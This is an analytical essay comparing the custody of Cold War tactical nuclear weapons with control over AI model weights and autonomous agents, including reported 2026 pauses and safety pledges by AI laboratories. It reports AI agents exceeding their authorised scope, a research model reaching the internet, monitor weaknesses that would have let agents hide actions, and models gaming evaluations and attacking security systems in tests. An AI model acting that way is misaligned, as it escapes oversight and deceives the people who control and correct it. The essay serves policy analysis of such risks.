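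The bombs at Incirlik are the exception. They had little military use and plenty of substitutes, and custody was in doubt, yet they stayed. The sceptic can rightly answer that they had political value as a sign of the American commitment to Turkey. But if "value" covers every reason a government might have for keeping a weapon, no case could prove the explanation wrong. For the explanation to be testable, "value" has to mean military usefulness, judged before the decision.

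Even in that narrower sense, low military value does not explain why Cheney refused in spring 1991 to scrap the shells that Bush ordered destroyed in September. Nor does it explain why the General Staff had already secretly moved warheads out of the Caucasus and the Baltic.

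## What would custody of an autonomous AI agent mean?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a company's software, with little human direction. Its owner may worry, as the Soviet General Staff did in 1990, about what happens where control is weak. An agent consists of a trained model, software that connects the model to its tools, and computers that run both, so a guard cannot lock it in a bunker as a single object. The model, which is the hardest part to replace, is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

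### Four kinds of control

A nuclear shell could be in only one depot at a time, but any number of people can hold copies of the same model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access to a model. At the four most restricted levels, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders can at most send requests to the model or adapt it through the developer's systems. At the other three, the model is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the weights.

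Guarding weights means preventing anyone from copying them without permission. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL3 criminal syndicates or insiders. At SL5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public promise. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the strongest attackers, and that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

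One barrier to theft relies on the size of the file containing the model's weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends hardware that limits how much data can leave the computers holding the weights, so that a theft would be slow even if nobody noticed it. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need about three years at 10 kilobytes per second. Like a coded lock on a warhead, the limit gives guards more time to respond.

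The method works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than the model itself. Sending a million customers two kilobytes of text a minute each takes about 33 megabytes per second, enough to copy out the whole file in eight or nine hours. The limit therefore suits a closed research or government system better than a popular public service.

Authority over a nuclear weapon mainly concerns one decision, whether to use it, while an agent needs permissions covering which files it may open, which accounts it may use, how much it may spend, and when it must ask a person. Giving an agent passwords and a day's work resembles pre-delegating launch authority to military commanders, because someone sets the conditions in advance and may not be present when they need interpreting.

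The technical controls differ more. A permissive action link keeps a weapon inactive until the right code arrives, so the weapon stays inactive if the radio link fails. A running agent continues until something stops it, so the same failure may leave it active and unreachable. Engineers could reverse this by making the agent shut down unless it regularly receives a new code. That would bring back the always/never dilemma, because an enemy could switch off the whole force by blocking the codes.

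How much control an owner keeps depends largely on where the model runs. The table compares three deployments with a Soviet nuclear shell in 1991.

| Can the owner... | Nuclear shell in a depot | Model in the developer's data centres | Model on vehicles without a link | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count the copies? | Yes, if the records are good | Yes, apart from stolen ones | Only until an enemy captures a vehicle | No |
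| stop them? | It is inactive until someone arms it | Yes | Only through limits set in advance | No |
| take them back? | Yes, if guards and railways cooperate | Customers never receive one | Only from vehicles that return | No |

### A model in its developer's data centres

In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to supply models for classified work at the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, in data centres that users reach over a network, and not on "edge devices" such as computers aboard vehicles. OpenAI runs its own safety software, can update the programs that check how people use the models, and has security-cleared employees involved in the work.

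OpenAI's custody of the models it runs in the cloud resembles American custody of nuclear weapons in NATO, but OpenAI has an advantage over the young American guard at the German air base in 1960, because its cloud users never have the model's weights. The developer can count the copies it runs, shut them down or correct a fault in all of them. A shutdown cannot reverse what an agent has already done, such as deleting a customer's files or sending a message.

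Authority is harder to settle than possession. One of OpenAI's "red lines" is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract it published is narrower and states that the system will not independently direct such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". As worded, the clause does not cover weapons for which the rules require no human control. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it, and that the company could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

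OpenAI also argues that the agreement could not permit fully autonomous weapons because these would need a model on the device itself. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy has jammed its radio, but a weaker one for a drone with a working connection, which could in principle receive its instructions from a data centre. Keeping the weights in data centres therefore rules out some autonomous weapons, and OpenAI needs its software, staff and contract to rule out the others.

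### A model on vehicles without a link

Suppose an army installs a model on 500 vehicles that must operate where no radio signal reaches them. This case most closely resembles tactical nuclear weapons, because the vehicles are small, numerous and near the enemy, and headquarters cannot watch them. The army can limit each mission beforehand by area, time and type of target, but once a vehicle has left, nobody can change those limits, even to correct a mistake.

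A time limit would work like the renewable code. If each vehicle stopped after six hours without a new authorisation, a lost one would soon become harmless. But a vehicle would also stop if the enemy jammed it for six hours, and the army had given each vehicle its own model so that it could keep operating when jammed. Lemnitzer raised the same objection to coded locks on NATO's weapons in 1962.

Capture matters more for a model than for a nuclear shell, because an enemy who extracted the weights from one of the army's 500 vehicles would have the model that controlled the other 499, and could study it for inputs that confused them, whereas a thief who stole a shell would have only that shell. If each vehicle had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being captured each year, the army would have a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one in a year, as in the example of 500 nuclear depots. The risk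 would be much higher in a war. If the chance per vehicle rose to one in a hundred, the army's chance of losing at least one would be 99 per cent.

Limits on outgoing data would help little, because the enemy would have the computer itself. The vehicle would need something closer to the systems that destroy an American warhead's critical components when they detect tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on hardware that would protect weights even in very sensitive national security settings, for which it describes current protected processors as insufficient. It calls protection against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

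A warhead's serial number shows that it is the same warhead that left the depot. But an army that recovered all its AI-controlled vehicles after a war would still not know whether it had recovered every copy of their weights, because somebody could have copied the weights and left the originals intact.

### A model that anyone can download

A developer loses custody of an open-weight model on the day it publishes the weights. Websites that host models can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Download figures do not show how many copies exist, since one person can download a model and pass it on to a thousand others.

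A developer can build some control into a model before publishing it, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by removing dangerous material from its training data. Users can often undo the refusals with further training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data resisted such tampering ten times better than defences added afterwards, though filtering may also make the model less useful for legitimate work. Someone with the right material could still try to teach the model what the developer had left out. In nuclear terms, this is like removing a component from a weapon that will have no guard or lock.

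Publishing a model also has benefits that dispersing nuclear shells never had. Researchers can look for faults in an open model, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and people with little money can adapt it to neglected languages. For a model too weak to cause serious harm, these benefits may well justify giving up custody. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore argues for options between fully open and fully closed. One is to give a model to progressively larger groups before publishing it, so the developer can stop if an early group finds a danger.

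Open models also reduce the value of guarding closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If the gap stays that small, a company that guards a model perfectly will keep its abilities out of general circulation for less than a year before somebody publishes a similar model. Soviet depots did not have this problem with their nuclear shells, because nobody was about to give similar shells away.

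### Where the comparison holds

Many organisations already hold powerful models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but most such measures are voluntary. The Soviet armed services had to meet security standards set by the 12th GUMO, but no single body sets and enforces standards for everyone who holds a powerful model.

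AI agents, like tactical nuclear weapons, are hardest to supervise when they are far from central control. A developer that runs a model in its own data centre can monitor every request and correct the model overnight. It sees much less of what an agent does inside a customer's network, and nothing of what a downloaded copy does. The Soviet General Staff similarly had less direct control over its nuclear artillery shells than over its strategic missiles.

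People who use AI agents also face pressure to hand over authority to them. An army facing radio jamming has a reason to let a vehicle choose its own targets, much as commanders near the front had a reason to want nuclear launch authority. In civilian work the pressure comes from labour costs, because an agent that asks permission at every step saves little work.

Governments can add to this pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, refused to drop its objections to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Anthropic's statement that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" from the Department of War would change its position. The company expected the government to label it a supply chain risk and said it would go to court. In NATO, the state that owned the weapons decided how many to give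 its allies, whereas here a private company held the weights and its customer, the government, was asking for more freedom and had the power to punish it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a partial withdrawal may achieve much less than it did with warheads. Each warhead moved by train from Ukraine to Russia left one fewer in Ukraine, so even a half-finished withdrawal reduced the danger. If an owner deletes 9,999 of 10,000 copies of a model, whoever has the last one can make 9,999 more. Keeping control of 99 per cent of a model's copies, the share that Cheney assumed for Soviet warheads, could therefore be little better than controlling none.

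Recalling some copies would still reduce harm from agents malfunctioning where they were deployed, and would leave fewer places from which a thief could take the weights. Both benefits depend on the owner acting before anybody has an unauthorised copy.

Copying also makes theft harder to notice, because stolen weights are still on the owner's computers, whereas a stolen warhead is missing from its store, even if poor records delay the discovery. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is weaker evidence of good custody than the absence of any confirmed warhead theft since 1991, because valuable AI models have existed for a much shorter time and a government that stole one would have good reason to use it secretly.

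Another difference is that nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights, whereas Bush kept the right to put nuclear weapons back on ships. A developer that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year. Uncertainty about a model's dangers is therefore a stronger argument for delaying publication than uncertainty was for withdrawing shells, which an army could move back. However, delay makes researchers and poorer users wait.

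Unlike a warhead, an agent can also depart from its instructions. The rules for guarding nuclear weapons mainly deal with people, such as thieves, rebels, careless technicians and officers who might act alone. An owner could know where every copy of a model was, keep out every thief and still find that one agent was using its permissions for something nobody had asked for.

For this reason an agent resembles the battery commander as much as the shell. The Soviet Union separated the two by giving warheads to one organisation and guns to another. An owner can do something similar by letting an agent prepare a payment or an attack but requiring a person to approve it. That person has to judge whether to trust the agent, and tests are becoming a less reliable guide. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

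Some of the differences make AI easier to control. Moscow needed months, trains and the cooperation of new governments to collect its shells. A developer can stop a model within minutes, as long as the model is still in the developer's own data centres.

### Who has compared AI with nuclear weapons?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early atomic years, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, often serves as a model, although most of the works that discuss it also stress its limits.

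One of the best known is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. As Hatz explains, it adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war it cannot survive. In this version, states would refrain from trying to dominate through AI because rivals could sabotage their projects. The strategy also includes securing chips and model weights against "rogue actors". That part deals with custody, but it aims to stop others from acquiring dangerous AI, whereas the 1991 withdrawals were about weapons that a state already had and had placed badly.

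Hatz describes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding that used American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing to judge whether rivals could share "Permissive Action Links for AI". Ding found that complex safety technology was difficult to share without trust, because explaining it could expose secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Washington may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest. It suggests that talks on risk management or incident reports may be wiser than technical help, because technical help might also improve Chinese AI. The United States was in a similar position in 1991, when it depended on guards it did not command to secure Soviet nuclear weapons.

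Other authors have looked for something that inspectors could count. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concentrates on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to inspect than software. But inspectors who count chips learn little about an agent that somebody has already trained and published. Hatz notes that other advocates of chip controls concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

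Work in 2026 still relies on the analogy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of experts about applying nuclear lessons to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no historical analogy is perfect, but uses nuclear arms control as its main framework, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those shared intuitions make the analogy useful for explaining a danger, but they do not show that AI will behave like nuclear weapons.

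In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025), the American analysts Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the framework for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy. It has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, since even controls on advanced chips have not prevented smuggling. And its strategic value rises gradually with performance, while a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

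AI has no controllable ingredient, which is a strong objection to any plan for keeping it out of other countries' hands. This matters less to a company deciding whether to put its own model on a vehicle or leave it in a data centre. AI's wide range of uses weakens the comparison with 1991 more. The nuclear shells that armies gave up had no civilian customers, whereas a company that withdrew a popular agent would lose income and leave users without a tool they relied on.

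Another objection is that restraint would bind only honest countries. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects China to disregard rules on AI that the United States obeys, and compares this with Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. If that is right, it is a strong argument against a treaty without good inspections. There would still be some reason for unilateral restraint, because an agent that escapes its owner's control can harm that owner whatever China does.

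None of these comparisons uses the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, and nobody else appears to have applied them to AI agents, so critics have not yet tested the comparison made here. This gap is a little surprising, because Hatz finds that the difficulty of verification comes up throughout the literature on AI agreements, and the initiatives were the largest nuclear cuts made without verification. Perhaps writers looking for a model to copy prefer treaties and agencies because they leave behind texts and rules.

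The closest work is *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill 2026), a United Nations study of unilateral steps that covers the 1991 initiatives. It identifies possible uses for such steps in space and biological weapons but does not discuss AI agents. It also finds that unilateral initiatives may work better once weapons development has levelled off, as it had for the United States and the Soviet Union by 1991. AI models are still improving quickly, so a developer that held back could expect to fall further behind with each new generation.

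Companies would have to take many of the first steps with AI, because they possess most of the weights. The study offers one precedent for involving them. After the United States promised in 2022 not to test destructive ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, 54 companies from 17 countries endorsed such commitments. But those companies were supporting a limit on governments that would help protect their own satellites from debris. An AI company that withdrew its agents would be limiting its own business.

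## Has fear of losing control held back the deployment of AI agents?

In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories acted outside the limits their developers had set. The companies then faced a choice like Moscow's over its scattered warheads. They could withdraw the agents, or leave them in use and add safeguards. They paused a good deal of work, but almost all of it was training and testing on computers they already controlled. Customers kept the agents they had and soon received more capable ones.

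### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI described its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the pause's partial end on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic gave its account on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Much of the work the two companies stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for completing them.

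| Company | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs first, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, July–August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run itself; some small experiments stayed on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools | Probably 6 to 11 days | Training and internal use on 1 October, with no internet access during training |
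| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely | Nothing at the time of the report |
| Anthropic, July–August | Outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Over by 31 August | Both, with new safeguards |
| Anthropic, July–August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most; some were still on hold on 31 August |

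OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during its summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even so, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model over cyber concerns before.

The September pause covered more work but was probably shorter. OpenAI announced it by 25 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and ended it on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, which would mean the pause lasted at most 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, but this seems to be a typo for 20 September, since the earlier date would mean OpenAI waited three weeks to announce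 its response.

Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was the most restrictive step, because it kept the model from the public altogether. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests.

Anthropic had also slowed some work before the summer. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That may have cost the business more than the August pauses did, but Anthropic was worried about outside attackers as well as its own agents.

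OpenAI's motives were mixed too. It said it slowed down in August because of the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Criminals could misuse such a model, so a company might be cautious about releasing it even if it did not fear losing control. But criminals cannot normally use a model that is still in training, so the pauses in training are the better evidence that the companies feared what their own agents might do.

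### Locks and guards again

The companies used the pauses to strengthen their safeguards, much as Kennedy's officials did when they ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, it expects them to stop the activity. Even if OpenAI meets those targets, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble.

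When a model under test tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, Anthropic's new detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

These barriers cost money and have gaps. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. On 22 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the repairs. By then OpenAI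 had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The releases that went ahead

Anthropic released its model Fable 5.1 at the start of September, while some of its training environments were still on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after placing the model at the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described Astra as a step towards agents that do complex professional work on their own.

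A company can consistently release some models while pausing the training of others. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time before, so there was no reason to hold it back unless new problems appeared. It judges that both companies paused substantially, though far less than campaigners for a general halt want. Anthropic could add that its public models have their usual cyber safeguards, while the models in its July incidents were running without them.

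OpenAI argued that Astra was safer than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI built and ran the test itself, in simulations, and a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. If the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra are right, the good behaviour did not reliably carry over to the next version.

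OpenAI did limit Astra's release. It gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and it monitors the public version for unauthorised actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues, so the check relies partly on a customer who wants the task finished. If the task comes from software that calls the model directly, it stops without this review.

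Elon Musk, who runs the rival laboratory xAI, suggested a different kind of restraint in September. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be closer to the 1991 withdrawals, since it would limit where a capability goes without restricting its development. The companies' pauses that summer had mostly restricted development instead.

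### Amodei's offer and Altman's reply

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did not call for a halt. He proposed three steps:

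1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step on its own. OpenAI head Sam Altman said the same day that his company would take it too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports Musk's endorsement.

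This closely resembles the exchange between Bush and Gorbachev in form. One side acted without waiting for an agreement, invited its rivals to follow, and got a public promise in return. Altman answered within a day, while Gorbachev took eight days. Both plans also combine unilateral and joint steps. Bush's unconditional cuts went ahead, while his proposals for joint action stalled or changed. Amodei's first step needs nobody's consent, but he acknowledged that some kinds of coordination in his second step would be legally difficult without government support.

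The two companies then carried out their promises differently. Anthropic began giving METR access on 15 October, 33 days after the essay, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can tell the public what kind it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

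OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord of September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. He hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access Altman promised, but for now it looks like a weaker reply than Gorbachev's.

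The larger difference from 1991 is that Anthropic and OpenAI promised inspections without cuts, whereas Bush and Gorbachev promised deep cuts and allowed no inspections. Inspections could correct the main weakness of the 1991 pledges, since evaluators inside a company can see whether it follows its own rules. Amodei expected this to make later agreements between companies easier. However, an evaluator who finds a dangerous agent can only publish the fact. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank.

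### Pledges and presidents

In February, Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise of restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it has no significant lead over its competitors. The company had always reserved the right to change the policy if other developers did not accept similar limits.

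A public list of safety goals has replaced the pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic calls these goals "no hard commitments" but says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Six months later Anthropic paused part of its training anyway. It was evidently willing to stop particular work for a few weeks after something had gone wrong, but not to promise an open-ended stop while its rivals continued. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defended the shorter kind of pause, arguing that pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted her and added that nothing guarantees companies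 will take that time under market pressure. It also reported that several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left OpenAI, which matters while the developer alone decides when to stop.

The American government has not made that decision for the companies. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Auditing an agent does not restrict where the company may deploy it. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also said the technology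 was almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

In 1991 Bush wanted a larger withdrawal than his defence secretary did, and he could order one because his government owned the weapons. The positions were almost reversed in 2026, when the heads of two companies asked for a slower pace and the president objected to restraint.

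### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI on 25 and 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, which match except in small ways. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

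Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use the talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He still described the incident channel as something they had agreed to establish, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

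Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days earlier. China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

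If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in another, an incident channel between the two governments might keep the victim from treating the attack as deliberate, because the other side could quickly explain it. The channel would not prevent the agent from escaping human control. In 1991 American and Soviet officials also discussed how to store and move warheads safely, but both governments were already withdrawing them.

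### Autonomous weapons

The only statement on military use from the Shenzhen meeting came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control.

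What the agreement covers depends on the meaning of "major". A nuclear strike is certainly major, and a single drone attacking a truck probably is not. If the agreement leaves out small weapons near the front, it has the same gap as START, which left out artillery shells. Taking part in a decision can also mean anything from approving each target to choosing an area in the morning and leaving the drones to search it.

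American policy also does not require a person to approve every attack. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In August 2023 the Pentagon also started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The programme aimed to disperse forces, since many small systems are harder to destroy than a few large ones.

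China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would let an army build and store the weapons, which would preserve central custody in peacetime. The ban would be least reliable in a war, when commanders would want to deploy them.

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards more autonomy, and engineers have built drones that can follow a chosen target on their own for the last part of the flight. Small attack drones destroy themselves or run out of power within hours, so a lost one does not stay dangerous for years as a stolen shell might. An army therefore has less reason to worry about each lost drone than about the software inside it.

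Neither the statements from Shenzhen nor the policies described above provide an example of a state withdrawing a dispersed autonomous weapon because it feared losing control of it. That is weak evidence that none has, because an army that did so would not want to tell an enemy that its weapons were unreliable. Even the Soviet removals of 1990 stayed secret at the time. A withdrawal could also look like an ordinary decision to replace a poor product, or take the form of a software update that makes drones wait for permission.

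### Do the conditions for withdrawal apply?

The nuclear cases suggested six conditions under which fear of losing custody might lead to withdrawal. Some apply to AI agents more than others, and two work differently than they did in 1991.

**Little value left** is the condition that AI agents most clearly fail to meet. By 1991 the armies had little use for nuclear shells, while companies expect each new generation of agents to do more paid work than the last. Optimists about restraint can reply that an agent that ignores its limits is worth less to customers, who may be liable for what it does. That would help explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company in that position has a strong incentive to fix the agent and sell it, which would make the shelving a delay rather than a withdrawal.

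Instead of an agent with wide permissions, a company can often offer one that asks before it acts, or one without the most dangerous functions, as OpenAI did with Astra. Restraint may spread furthest this way, because the customer still gets a useful product. But such an agent is slower and sometimes stops legitimate work, as OpenAI warned its users, so customers may switch to a rival with looser limits. An army facing heavy jamming, by contrast, has no equally good substitute for a drone that can act alone.

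**An easing rivalry.** Trump and Xi were on friendly terms in November, but their governments were still fighting over chips. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Beijing could reasonably see that as an attempt to win the AI race while slowing it down. Between companies, Altman's agreement with Amodei is a hopeful sign, but Anthropic is preparing to go public, which will bring in new investors who expect growth.

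The companies' own reports leave little doubt that technical control has been inadequate. In the nuclear cases, governments responded to this problem by improving control, and so far the AI companies have done the same. That may not always be enough, because the monitors have to keep up with models whose hacking skills are growing. Kennedy's coded locks on nuclear warheads faced no such problem. OpenAI expects models to do most of this security work soon, including defence against other models. Its second pause began less than a month after it had restarted the largest run under new safeguards. If such failures keep happening, companies may conclude that better safeguards cannot solve the problem and start to hold some agents back from deployment.

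**The ability to retrieve the agent.** In 1991 the ability to retrieve the weapons favoured withdrawal because it was about to end. A company that runs an agent in its own data centres can switch it off this year or next, so it can deploy the agent now and withdraw it only if trouble arises. This makes an early withdrawal less likely, unless the company expects to lose the ability to switch the agent off.

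Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, powerful agents pursuing the wrong aims could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies could not recall agents running on other people's machines. Companies that believed his forecast would face a deadline like the one the Soviet General Staff faced in the Caucasus. The forecast is uncertain, though, and Amodei is arguing for a slower pace. Models that anyone can download can't be recalled once they are published, so for them the deadline has already passed.

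Altman's quick reply gives some support to the expectation that when one company shows restraint, others will follow. Two companies have also now paused training without going out of business, which makes a third pause easier to defend to investors. But giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a product, and OpenAI appears to have delivered less than Altman promised.

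Withdrawing unilaterally is harder for an AI company than it was for Bush because more parties are involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six companies independently has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing control of an agent with serious results. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. If one company withdraws all its agents and the rest carry on, the chance falls only to 23 per cent, and by even less if customers move to the other five. The company that withdrew would bear the whole cost and remove about one-seventh of the total risk. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the tactical nuclear weapons, so Bush needed only one other country to reciprocate.

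A company still has its own reasons to act, since it may be liable for the damage its agents cause and would suffer most from the scandal. Those reasons are probably enough to produce more short pauses, tighter permissions and closer monitoring, but they are much less likely to make a company give up an agent that sells well and has not yet caused harm. Competition will probably outweigh fear in that case unless a government imposes the same limit on every company, or an accident makes such agents too expensive to insure.
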